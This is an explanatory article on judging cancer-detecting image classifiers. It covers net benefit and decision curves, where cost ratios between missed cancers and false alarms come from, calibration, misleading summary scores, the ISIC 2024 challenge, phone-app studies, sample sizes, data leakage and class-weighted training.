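Developers often aim for a fixed sensitivity, say 95%, instead of stating how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed cancer. A fixed target is simpler to explain and audit, but it still implies a trade-off between the two errors, and that trade-off changes from clinic to clinic. If only 30 of the 1,000 referrals were cancers, moving from B to A would add about 181 false alarms for each extra cancer found, twice as many as before.

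### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin proposed a standard way of making such comparisons in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. Their measure, *net benefit*, credits a classifier with every cancer it flags and deducts a fraction of a cancer for every false alarm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

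$$\text{net benefit} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} - (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence}) \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

where t is the threshold. The last fraction is the odds at the threshold, which equal one divided by the cost ratio. At a threshold of 5% they are 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one cancer found. For the 1,000 referrals:

- Setting A: 0.057 − 0.545/19 ≈ 0.028
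- Setting B: 0.054 − 0.282/19 ≈ 0.039
- Refer everyone: 0.060 − 0.940/19 ≈ 0.011

B's 0.039 is equivalent to finding 39 cancers per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Compared with referring everyone, B avoids 658 false alarms but misses six cancers. Each missed cancer counts as 19 false alarms, so B saves the equivalent of 544 needless appointments.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold. Some points for this example, with "refer no one" always at zero:

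| Threshold | Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 0.0543 | 0.0526 | 0.0553 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.0515 | 0.0512 | 0.0505 |
| 3% | 32 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.004 | 0.023 | −0.044 |

These columns hold sensitivity and specificity fixed. A proper decision curve for a classifier that returns probabilities recalculates both at each threshold, because a lower threshold flags more lesions.

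Vickers and colleagues insist on first agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harms, and then seeing which option has the highest net benefit across that range. A common misreading is to set the threshold where the curve is highest. Their example is prostate biopsy for men with a raised PSA (a blood test), where they would consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% before a biopsy. A prediction model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man, except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. They thought such low thresholds far-fetched for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

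Net benefit doesn't count the effort of running the classifier. To include it, Vickers and colleagues suggest choosing the largest number of patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the classifier's net benefit. A hospital willing to photograph 500 patients to find one cancer would subtract 0.002. At a 1% threshold, this is more than A's lead of 0.001 over referring everyone, so A would no longer be the better choice.

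### Where cost ratios come from

Researchers often assume a ratio. Pereira and Cordeiro (2026), in *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, use a ratio of 20 for skin and bowel tissue and say the literature has no agreed figure. Better-grounded sources exist, but their ratios differ by a factor of several hundred.

A health-economic model builds the ratio from its parts. Suppose a missed cancer costs a patient an average of 0.2 years of healthy life and the hospital £1,000 in extra treatment, and the health service values a healthy year at £25,000. The total is £6,000. If a false alarm uses up a £200 appointment, the ratio is 30. If one false alarm in three also leads to a £300 biopsy, the average false alarm costs £300 and the ratio drops to 20. (These are invented figures. The 0.2 years is the hardest to estimate, partly because of overdiagnosis.)

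More basic inputs to real models are also uncertain. In the model that DERM's maker submitted to NICE, cost-effectiveness depended heavily on the specificity of dermatologists who review photographs without the software. Estimates of that specificity ranged from 35% to 84.3%. Among 940 benign lesions, the low estimate gives 611 false alarms and the high one gives 148.

Referral policy also implies a ratio between the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of an unnecessary referral. In its guideline on recognising cancer in general practice, NICE chose a 3% risk of cancer as the level that justifies an urgent referral, with exceptions such as lower thresholds for children. Few of its earlier recommendations had gone below 5%. The developers weighed the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, so the change amounts to raising the ratio from about 19 to about 32. A false alarm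 from a skin classifier uses up much the same specialist appointment, so 32 is a natural starting point for the urgent pathway.

The 3% in this policy is an average over everyone with a given symptom, and some of them have a much lower risk. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, illustrate the gap with CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Women at or above the cut-off have an average risk of 9%, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of about 1%. The average implies a ratio of 10, but acting on a result at the cut-off implies 99. NICE's policy therefore probably accepts more than 32 false alarms per cancer for the last few cancers it finds.

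Biopsy counts need the same care. In the trial where doctors removed 3.7 benign lesions for every malignant one, the average lesion they removed had about a 21% chance of being malignant. The least suspicious ones had a lower chance, so the number of benign removals the doctors would accept to find one more malignant lesion was above 3.7, by an unknown amount. That number should also be lower than the number of unnecessary appointments they would accept, because each removal is an operation.

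Surveys of patients produce by far the largest ratios. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), Boone, Mallett and colleagues offered 75 patients and 50 professionals a choice between two bowel scans. The more sensitive scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but raised more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false alarms to find that one cancer, and the median professional would accept 1,250.

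Those answers are hard to take literally. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 accepted even the largest increase on offer, which was 4,250 false alarms. Participants had been told that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel once in 500 times, so 4,250 colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations. The smallest increase on offer was 250 false alarms, so the survey couldn't distinguish a ratio of 20 from one of 200. Of 47 people who at first accepted any number of false alarms for a cancer, 16 changed their minds during the interviews after the researchers stressed the harms.

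*Preferences for cancer investigation*, by Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues, reports another survey, in which 3,469 people at English general practices read descriptions of symptoms with a stated cancer risk of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. In the first case they read, 88% wanted tests. Wanting tests at a 1% risk implies a ratio of at least 99 between the harm of a missed cancer and the harm of an unnecessary test. But the size of the risk made little difference to the answers, except for bowel cancer. Many people may therefore have been expressing a wish to know rather than weighing the two harms.

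Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, found a much lower ratio when they asked 1,018 British adults to choose between hypothetical screening programmes. In the statistical model of those choices, each extra missed cancer lowered a programme's appeal by 0.022 and each extra false alarm lowered it by 0.002. A missed cancer therefore counted about 11 times as much as a false alarm, although rounding in these figures means the ratio could be anywhere from about 9 to 15.

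The ratio of 11 excludes the risk of death, which is most of what makes a missed cancer frightening, because the survey listed deaths separately. Each death lowered the appeal by at least 0.27, as much as 135 false alarms did. If one missed cancer in ten led to a death, the combined ratio would be about 25. The ratio is also an average over a divided group. About two-thirds of participants favoured screening so strongly that they would probably have chosen it even if it prevented no deaths or cancers.

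| Source | False alarms per missed cancer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dennison and colleagues, deaths counted separately | 11 | 8% |
| Pereira and Cordeiro, assumed | 20 | 4.8% |
| Dennison and colleagues, if one miss in ten is fatal | 25 | 3.9% |
| NICE, current referral threshold | 32 | 3% |
| Boone and colleagues, professionals | 1,250 | 0.08% |
| Boone and colleagues, patients | 4,250 | 0.02% |

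None of these surveys asked about skin. For photographs on the urgent pathway, it looks defensible to count a missed cancer as 20 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower end is close to NICE's old threshold, and the upper end corresponds to a 1% risk, at which most people still say they want tests. Setting B is better over most of that range, but A is better at the top, so a hospital choosing between them would have to debate which ratio to use.

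### Who pays for each mistake

The patient bears most of the harm from a missed cancer, whereas much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the health service and other patients in the queue. Hospital managers have to consider that queue, which patients answering a survey have no reason to do. This alone would lead patients to choose a higher ratio than the hospital does, even if they agreed on how bad a late-diagnosed melanoma is.

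Doctors have their own reason to favour a high ratio, since a missed melanoma can lead to a lawsuit and an unneeded appointment rarely does. When NICE considered DERM, lay committee members feared missed cancers, while some clinicians feared that the software would label low-risk lesions as high risk and increase biopsies.

Boone and colleagues ask whose values should count and leave the question open. Professionals know more about what tests do, but patients undergo them and, as taxpayers, pay for them. It would be reasonable to use patients' views to decide how much weight to give harms to patients, such as worry and delayed treatment, and to have the health service add the cost of the appointment and its effect on the queue. A single ratio from a survey mixes these together.

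The price of a false alarm also varies with the queue, although the formula treats it as constant. If a clinic has 400 urgent appointments for every 1,000 referrals, it can see all 336 patients flagged by B but only 400 of the 602 flagged by A. The other 202 wait, and some of them have cancer. In a full clinic, an extra false alarm can therefore delay the diagnosis of a cancer that the classifier caught.

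For tissue slides, the ratio depends mostly on what follows a flag, so the same program needs different thresholds for different uses. If a pathologist rereads every flagged slide, a false alarm takes a few minutes to correct, and a ratio in the hundreds is easy to justify. If treatment followed directly, a false alarm could leave a man incontinent, and even a ratio of 5, with a threshold of 17%, might be too high.

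### Making a predicted 5% mean 5%

The threshold rule assumes that the probabilities are right. A classifier is *calibrated* if about 5 in every 100 lesions that it rates at 5% are cancers, and the same holds at other probabilities. To show why this matters, Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients just as well, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would be told 4% and skip his biopsy. They also cite a real prostate model that did worse than biopsying every man with a raised PSA, because it underestimated the risk.

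Neural networks often err by being too sure of themselves, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The usual repair takes a set of lesions that the network never trained on and fits two numbers, a and b, in

$$\ln\frac{p_{new}}{1-p_{new}} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of b below 1 pulls extreme probabilities back towards the middle, and changing a moves them all up or down. Suppose the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.5. A lesion the network rated at 1% then has a corrected probability of about 9%. With a threshold of 5%, this patient would have been sent home based on the uncorrected probability.

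As long as b is positive, the correction keeps the lesions in the same order of suspicion, so it can't help the network tell a melanoma from a mole. It only puts the threshold where the clinic meant it to be. The clinic could get the same result by leaving the probabilities alone and moving the threshold. In this example, a 5% threshold on the corrected probabilities is equivalent to a 0.28% threshold on the uncorrected ones. Elkan recommends finding such a threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, an older method that has the same overconfidence.

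Checking calibration at low probabilities takes a lot of patients. If 400 lesions each have a 5% chance of being cancer, the expected number of cancers is 20, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. A new clinic may need months to collect 400 lesions with predicted risks close to 5%, with reliable diagnoses for the patients it sent home.

Calibration can also fail when a good classifier moves to a place where cancer is rarer. Elkan gives a correction for this. If b is now the share of cancers where the classifier learned its probabilities and b′ the share where the hospital uses it, then in terms of odds his formula is

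$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a classifier was trained on pictures of which 20% were cancers and now reads referrals of which 6% are. The odds of cancer among the referrals are about 0.26 times the odds in the training pictures, so a predicted 10% becomes 2.8%. The clinic's threshold stays at 5%, since the harms haven't changed, but that now corresponds to an uncorrected prediction of about 17%. A clinic that skipped the correction would flag many lesions whose true risk was well under 5%. If the classifier moved from a place where cancer is rare to one where it is common, skipping the correction would cause missed cancers.

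The formula assumes that only the share of cancers has changed, and that the cancers and benign lesions each look the same as before. That is doubtful when one set comes from a specialist clinic and the other from family doctors, whose patients may have earlier melanomas and different benign lesions. Both shares must also use the same definition of cancer, which the roughly 20% in HAM10000 and the 6% among urgent referrals do not. If a hospital has enough local cases, refitting a and b on them is safer than using the formula.

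### The cheapest remedy

Changing the threshold requires no new images or retraining. The free library scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the best threshold for given costs. The clinic should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure its performance on another. It should also fix the threshold before any trial begins, as the PROVE-AI trial of a melanoma classifier did.

Developers often build the costs into training instead, for example by making each cancer count 20 times. Elkan proves that a program with a 50% cut-off will behave as if its threshold were t if developers multiply the number of benign training examples by t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 4.8%, that means keeping one benign example in 20. He still advises training on the original data and setting the threshold afterwards, because rebalancing had little effect on the learning methods he studied. *Minimum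 Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) also treats a calibrated model with an adjusted threshold as generally equivalent to cost-sensitive training.

Elkan was writing about Bayesian methods and decision trees, and his advice may not apply to neural networks. A network that can't get every probability right might estimate those near 5% more accurately if its training concentrated on that region.

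Pereira and Cordeiro's results give that idea little support. They trained a network on small versions of the HAM10000 pictures, with and without a 20-fold weight on malignant lesions. Weighting raised sensitivity from 70.9% to 85.2% and lowered specificity from 87.4% to 75.8%. On the 2,005 test pictures, this cut missed cancers from about 114 to 58 and raised false alarms from about 204 to 390. The chance that the network would score a random malignant lesion above a random benign one hardly changed, going from 89.7% to 89.0%. So the weighted network was no better at telling the lesions apart and mostly just flagged more of them as malignant. On patches of bowel tissue, the same weighting changed almost nothing.

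At their ratio of 20, the ordinary network's mistakes were equivalent to 2,484 false alarms and the weighted network's to about 1,550. Flagging every picture would have produced 1,613, so the ordinary network was worse than no classifier and the weighted one only slightly better. A third network, trained with the same weights and DivideMix, a method for coping with unreliable labels, missed only 9 cancers and raised 777 false alarms, equivalent to about 957 false alarms in total. It ranked lesions slightly worse than the other two, at 88.0%, but did better because it flagged more of them, which a lower threshold on the ordinary network would also have done.

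Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A melanoma that the network rates as less suspicious than almost every mole will be missed at any usable threshold. Better training or better images might catch it, but a developer can show that only by first setting a fair threshold for the old classifier.

Suppose a hospital runs setting B, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and a vendor offers a retrained version with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. The vendor can truthfully advertise three fewer missed cancers per 1,000 referrals. But the hospital could already find those three by switching to setting A, which also has 95% sensitivity, with 42% specificity. Compared with setting A, the retraining adds eight points of specificity, or about 75 fewer false alarms per 1,000 referrals.

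## Measuring missed cancers and false alarms on a test set

The vendor's claim of three fewer missed cancers would come from a *test set*, which is a set of cases with known diagnoses that the developers kept out of training. A hospital can check such a claim only if the vendor publishes both sensitivity and specificity, measured at a threshold fixed beforehand. A classifier that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity and one that clears everybody has 100% specificity, so neither figure is enough alone. Many papers report only a single summary score, and some of these scores can be high even for a useless classifier.

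### Four scores for the same 1,000 referrals

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. *F1* is calculated separately for each group. For cancers, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cancers found}}{2 \times \text{cancers found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed cancers}}$$

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all groups, here cancer and benign. For the 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, the scores are:

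| | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy | Critical error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 45% | 0.38 | 69% | 5% |
| Setting B | 71% | 0.55 | 80% | 10% |
| Flag everyone | 6% | 0.06 | 50% | 0% |
| Clear everyone | 94% | 0.48 | 50% | 100% |

Calling every lesion benign gives the best accuracy. Researchers often use macro F1 to keep a common class from outweighing a rare one, but calling every lesion benign also beats setting A on macro F1, because its F1 of 0.97 for benign lesions more than makes up for its F1 of zero for cancers.

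Balanced accuracy is an improvement because it scores both useless programs at 50%. But it weighs missed cancers against false alarms according to the mix of lesions in the test set. Finding one more of the 60 cancers raises sensitivity by 1.67 points, and clearing one more of the 940 benign lesions raises specificity by 0.11 points, so one missed cancer counts as much as 15.7 false alarms. That ratio happens to be near the low end of the range that looked defensible for skin. With 200 cancers among the 1,000 lesions, it would be 4, although a missed cancer would be just as harmful.

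A program that flags everyone gets the best critical error rate. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested several ways of penalising missed cancers during training, and one version cut the critical error rate on ISIC 2018 to 3.58%, compared with 39.09% for ordinary training. They concluded that this version had learned to call most pictures malignant, and they preferred one with a rate of 18.24%. Their three measures didn't include specificity, so the sign of over-flagging was a drop in macro F1 from 0.649 to 0.455.

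The same suspicion applies to their breast results. One network had a critical error rate of only 0.59% on BreaKHis, but its accuracy was 47.8% and its macro F1 over eight tumour types was 0.101. A classifier that gave every image the same label and had the same accuracy would have a macro F1 of 0.081. The network may therefore have almost always predicted one common cancer.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) judged 32 measures by two requirements. A measure should, on average, give correct probabilities at least as good a score as wrong ones, and it should either leave out the harms of mistakes or weigh them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both requirements.

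Their example of the first failure is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, it underestimated the risk. Correcting the probabilities raised sensitivity and lowered specificity at the recommended 10% threshold, where one missed cancer counts as nine false alarms. Accuracy and F1 both got worse even though the corrected probabilities were closer to the truth, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have wrongly kept the uncorrected model.

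The *area under the curve* (AUC) doesn't depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of benign cases flagged, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen benign case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Settings A and B have the same AUC because they are two thresholds on one classifier.

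A buyer who sees only a classifier's AUC can't tell how many patients it would send for a biopsy or whether it is poorly calibrated. Some researchers call AUC misleading when cancers are rare, because a classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUC measures ranking and was never a measure of usefulness, and they seem right.

### The partial area in the ISIC 2024 challenge

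The ISIC 2024 challenge set a much harder ranking task than earlier contests. Its pictures were small crops from total-body photographs and covered nearly every visible lesion on each patient. The final test had 342 cancers among 370,704 lesions, or one in 1,084 (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025, *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*). The 2016 contest had 75 melanomas among 379 pictures (*Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*).

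The organisers scored entries only on the part of the curve above 80% sensitivity, since no clinic would want a threshold that misses more cancers than that. This *partial area* is

$$\text{pAUC} = \int_{0.8}^{1} \text{specificity}(s)\,ds$$

where s is the sensitivity. It equals 0.2 times the average specificity at sensitivities from 80% to 100%. A perfect classifier scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. If straight lines join settings A and B to the ends of the curve, their classifier scores about 0.11, for an average specificity of 55%.

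The winning entry scored 0.1726, which corresponds to an average specificity of 86%, and had a full AUC of 0.967. It flagged about 51 lesions for each cancer found when the threshold was set to catch 80% of the cancers, and 98 when it was set to catch 90%.

Those 98 flags per cancer correspond to a specificity of about 92%. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the 2016 pictures, nearly three in four flags would be melanomas, only because melanomas are more common in that set.

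The averages also don't show how many more lesions a classifier must flag to find the last cancers. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% finds about 34 more cancers and flags more than 16,000 more lesions, or roughly 475 for each extra cancer. If every flag led to an urgent appointment, this would be far beyond a ratio of 20 to 100. The extra flags are easier to justify when a dermatologist is already examining the patient and a flag means a closer look at one more spot.

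Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas in general, because setting a minimum sensitivity has the same weakness as fixing a 95% target. The partial area is a reasonable compromise for ranking contest entries, but a hospital that has an idea of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm would learn more from net benefit.

A second weakness is that the score, which measures specificity only above 80% sensitivity, depends on just the lowest-scoring fifth of the cancers, about 68 lesions. If a classifier ranked one of these cancers near the top of the benign lesions instead of in the middle, its score would rise by about 0.0014. The top five entries were less than 0.001 apart, so their order is weak evidence of which was best.

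Error counts also depend on how lesions are labelled. The organisers counted actinic keratosis as benign, whereas the ISIC 2018 grouping counts it as malignant. They also counted 369,788 lesions as benign without a biopsy, so verification bias could hide some missed cancers.

### Ten phone apps

Ten phone apps for assessing skin lesions did poorly in a study that *Annals of Internal Medicine* published on 1 December 2026. A team led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University tested them with two photographs from each of 193 patients. Of the lesions, 110 were benign and 83 were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas.

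AI apps for recognising skin cancer ranged in sensitivity from 42.2% to 96.4%, and in specificity from 0% to 80%, according to a Russian news report by Гоменюк (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*. The most sensitive app missed 3 of the 83 malignant lesions, and the least sensitive missed 48. At least one app flagged every benign lesion. Two apps reached 90% sensitivity and one reached 80% specificity, but no app reached both.

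Two apps caught all 20 melanomas but had a specificity of 15% or less. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who wasn't part of the study, points out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that another app missed all 20. An app that gives everyone the same answer could truthfully be advertised as having "caught every melanoma" or "flagged none of your harmless moles", depending on the answer.

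Cancers and precancers made up 43% of the lesions in this study, a far higher share than among people who photograph their own moles at home. An app that flagged every lesion would be right 43% of the time here, but only 6% of the time among the urgent referrals.

Negative predictive values mislead in the opposite direction, making a classifier look better than it is. Calling every case benign gives a negative predictive value of 94% among the urgent referrals and would give 99.9% in the ISIC 2024 test. A maker that advertises 99% should therefore also state the value that calling every case benign would give in the same test.

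### How much 60 cancers can show

A classifier that catches 57 of 60 cancers has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but another 60 patients could give a different count. A *95% confidence interval* shows which true values fit the result reasonably well. In the usual exact method, the lower limit is the sensitivity at which 57 or more catches would occur 2.5% of the time, about 86% here. The upper limit is the sensitivity at which 57 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, about 99%. For the hospital, this range means about one to eight missed cancers per 1,000 referrals.

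The same test set gives a much more precise estimate of specificity, because it has 940 benign lesions. Setting A's specificity of 42% has an interval of about 39% to 45%.

A perfect score on a small number of cancers is weak evidence that a classifier rarely misses them. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of 20 melanomas is (1 − m)²⁰. This chance is 5% when m is about 14%, so the two apps that caught all 20 could still miss nearly one melanoma in seven. By the same arithmetic, the app that caught none probably has a true sensitivity below 14%.

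Older app studies were even smaller. DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses* describes a review in which one app, SkinScan, found none of five melanomas. That result alone is compatible with a sensitivity as high as 45%. Another app, SkinVision, had a sensitivity of 80% (confidence interval 63% to 92%) in two studies with a total of 61 cancers or precancers.

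To know a sensitivity of 95% to within two points either way, a hospital needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

cancers. At 6% prevalence, that means about 7,600 referrals. Van Calster and colleagues mention an early rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases in the rarer group, though more specific calculations now exist. With 95 of 100 cancers caught, the interval would still run from about 89% to 98%.

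Comparing two classifiers takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same lesions, because only the cancers on which they disagree affect the comparison. The vendor's retrained version detected 57 of 60 cancers, and the old version detected 54. In the case most favourable to the vendor, the new version detected three cancers that the old one missed and missed none that the old one detected. If two equally good classifiers disagreed on three cancers, one or the other would detect all three a quarter of the time. The hospital would need a larger test before paying for the upgrade.

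### Patches, slides and patients

Even a low false-alarm rate per patch, as noted earlier, can put a flag on almost every benign slide. For a slide of 1,000 patches, with a rate of 1% and errors that are independent of one another, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

If one flagged patch were enough to flag the slide, only about one benign slide in 23,000 would go unflagged. To keep false alarms to 5% of benign slides, the classifier could flag only about one benign patch in 19,500.

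Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring patches look alike. A tissue fold or an area of inflammation can cause dozens of false alarms on one slide while other slides have none. The formula would then overestimate how many benign slides have at least one false alarm, and the developer has to measure the size of that error on whole slides.

The rule that turns patch scores into a slide verdict, or *pooling*, matters as much as the patch scores. Four common rules are:

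- **Highest score.** The slide gets the score of its most suspicious patch. This can catch a tiny tumour, but one bad patch is enough for a false alarm.
- **Average score.** A single bad patch hardly matters, but neither does a small tumour. If 20 patches of tumour score 0.9 and the other 980 score 0.05, the average is 0.067, below that of a benign slide whose patches all score 0.08.
- **Number of flagged patches.** The program flags the slide if, say, 20 or more patches exceed a cut-off.
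- **Learned weights.** A second small network gives each patch a weight, combines the patches accordingly and classifies the result. Developers can train it with only a diagnosis for each slide, without anyone outlining the tumour.

Requiring more flagged patches before calling a slide malignant reduces false alarms but can miss small tumours. With 1,000 patches and a 1% false-alarm rate, a benign slide has about 10 flagged patches on average. Requiring 20 would flag only about 0.3% of benign slides, if errors were independent. But if a tumour fills 10 patches and the classifier recognises all of them, the slide still needs 10 false alarms elsewhere to reach 20. It would fall short almost half the time and be classified as benign.

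Patch rates also give the most weight to the largest tumours. If nine cancerous slides have 500 tumour patches each and a tenth has 20, a classifier that finds every patch on the nine slides and none on the tenth has a patch sensitivity of 99.6% but a slide sensitivity of 90%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates give critical error rates per patch for SICAPv2, the lowest being 0.81%, and nobody can convert these into a number of men with missed cancers.

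Error rates change again when they are counted per patient instead of per slide. Suppose each man's prostate biopsy produces 12 slides, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of benign slides. If errors are independent, 46% of men without cancer will have at least one flagged slide. A man with cancer on two slides counts as found if the classifier flags either one, so sensitivity is usually higher per man than per slide. The per-man figure can overstate the classifier's performance, because the slide it missed may be the one with grade 4 tissue that would change his treatment.

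The 342 skin cancers in the ISIC 2024 test set came from only 237 patients, so Kurtansky and colleagues also report sensitivity when a doctor looks at the 15 highest-scoring lesions on each patient and every patient with cancer counts equally. The winner's sensitivity was 73% by that measure, and the highest of any entry was 79%.

Confidence intervals should also be calculated by patient, because two lesions on one person's sun-damaged back aren't independent evidence. A simple method is to draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many patients as the original. The analyst recalculates the sensitivity on that sample, repeats the process 1,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

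### Keeping test patients out of training

*Data leakage* means that information about the test cases has reached the classifier before the test. It most often happens when researchers randomly split the data by picture instead of by patient. HAM10000's 10,015 pictures show only about 7,500 lesions, so some lesions appear in more than one picture. If a lesion has two pictures and a random 80% of all pictures go into training, then when one of the two is in the test set, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

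If the training set contains another image of a test lesion, the network may recognise the lesion instead of diagnosing it. Suppose it catches 98% of the cancers with such an image and 80% of the others. If half the test cancers have one, the measured sensitivity is 89%. The critical error rate then appears to be 11%, but it would be 20% at a new clinic, where none of the lesions were in the training set.

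This problem is worse for slides, because one slide yields thousands of patches with the same stain, scanner and patient. After a random split of patches, nearly every test patch has neighbours in the training set. Putting all of a patient's pictures, slides and patches on the same side of the split prevents this. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates don't say whether they split their data this way, which leaves some doubt about their rates.

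Splitting by patient doesn't catch an image that appears in two public collections under different names. Developers should compare every test image with every training image, using software that recognises copies even after cropping, rotation or resizing, and check the closest matches by eye. This comparison matters most when they add outside data or start from a network that someone else trained.

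Leakage can also come from the people running the test. If a developer uses the test set to pick the best of 50 versions and publishes its score, some of that version's lead will be luck.

The ISIC 2024 organisers guarded against most of this. No patient appeared in more than one subset, and contestants submitted code without seeing the test images. They could check their scores on a smaller public portion of the test set, which had 138 cancers, but the prizes depended on a private portion. Of the 4,998 final entries, 95.5% scored higher on the public portion than on the private one, and three of the five prize winners ranked more than 700 places higher on the private portion than on the public one.

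Kurtansky and colleagues attribute part of the gap to overfitting, since some teams submitted hundreds of versions for public scoring. The public portion may also have been easier, which could explain why almost everyone's score fell. Either way, a hospital that picked its classifier from the public ranking could easily have passed over the eventual winners.

The entries could still take one shortcut, because they could use the hospital's name as an input and most of the test hospitals had also supplied training pictures. A classifier can learn that cancers are more common in one hospital's pictures than in another's, which helps on this test but not at a hospital missing from its training data.

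### Sensitivity for each cancer

As with the Gleason grades, a classifier can have a good overall figure and still miss every case of one kind of cancer. The ISIC 2024 test had 190 basal cell carcinomas, 99 melanomas and 53 squamous cell carcinomas. A classifier that missed every squamous cell carcinoma and nothing else would have a sensitivity of 84.5%. One that missed 68 melanomas and nothing else would still reach 80%, even though it found fewer than a third of the melanomas.

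In the phone-app study, too, an app that missed all 20 melanomas but caught the other 63 cancers and precancers would have a sensitivity of 76%, which seems mediocre but not useless.

The ISIC winner had an AUC of 0.962 on melanoma, nearly as high as on all cancers together. At 80% sensitivity, it flagged 212 lesions for each melanoma found, compared with about 51 for each cancer overall, mostly because melanomas were less than a third of the cancers. The melanoma was the patient's highest-scoring lesion in 28% of cases. In 21%, it ranked below the top 5% of the patient's lesions, so on someone with 400 lesions a doctor would have to check at least 20 others first. Developers should look closely at those melanomas, because a modest change in the threshold won't catch them.

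Separate figures for each cancer rest on fewer cases, so their intervals are wider. If a classifier caught all 53 squamous cell carcinomas in a test set, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. Developers should still publish each figure with its case count so that readers can take the uncertainty into account.

### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things for every test: the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cancers and benign cases separately. They treat sensitivity and specificity as optional. If a clinic will run the classifier at one fixed threshold, both belong in the main results because they determine how many cancers it will miss and how many false alarms it will raise. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a structured tool that buyers can use to check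 the rest of a study's design for bias.

| Report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Missed cancers and false alarms | Counts at a threshold fixed before the test, beside those for flagging everyone and clearing everyone |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Both, with 95% intervals that treat each patient as one unit |
| Ranking and probabilities | AUC, calibration plot and predicted probabilities for cancers and benign cases |
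| Net benefit | A decision curve over the range of cost ratios that the clinic accepts |
| Predictive values | Recalculated for the clinic's own prevalence |
| Separate results | Sensitivity for each cancer type, and results by skin tone, camera or scanner |
| Unit | Lesion, patch, slide or patient, with the pooling rule for slides |
| Data split | Confirmation that no patient is on both sides, how the developer searched for duplicates, and how often anyone used the test set |

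## Training a classifier to miss fewer cancers

Developers can also try to prevent missed cancers during training by changing the loss so that some mistakes, or some images, count more. As with the vendor's retrained version, a fair test compares the new classifier with the old one at a lower threshold. Few researchers have made that comparison, and in most of the usable comparisons, lowering the threshold worked as well or better.

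### Making each cancer count several times

The simplest change is *class-weighted cross-entropy*, which multiplies the loss for each picture by a weight for its true diagnosis:

$$L = -w_y \ln p_y$$

If training weights cancers 20 times as heavily as benign lesions, the network learns odds of cancer that are 20 times too high. Flagging everything above 50% then has the same effect as training without weights and flagging everything above 4.8%.

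*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which the measurements for each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and both distributions have the same shape. In this case, changing the class weights shifts the boundary between the classes but doesn't turn it, so the classifier still ranks the lesions in the same order, from least to most suspicious.

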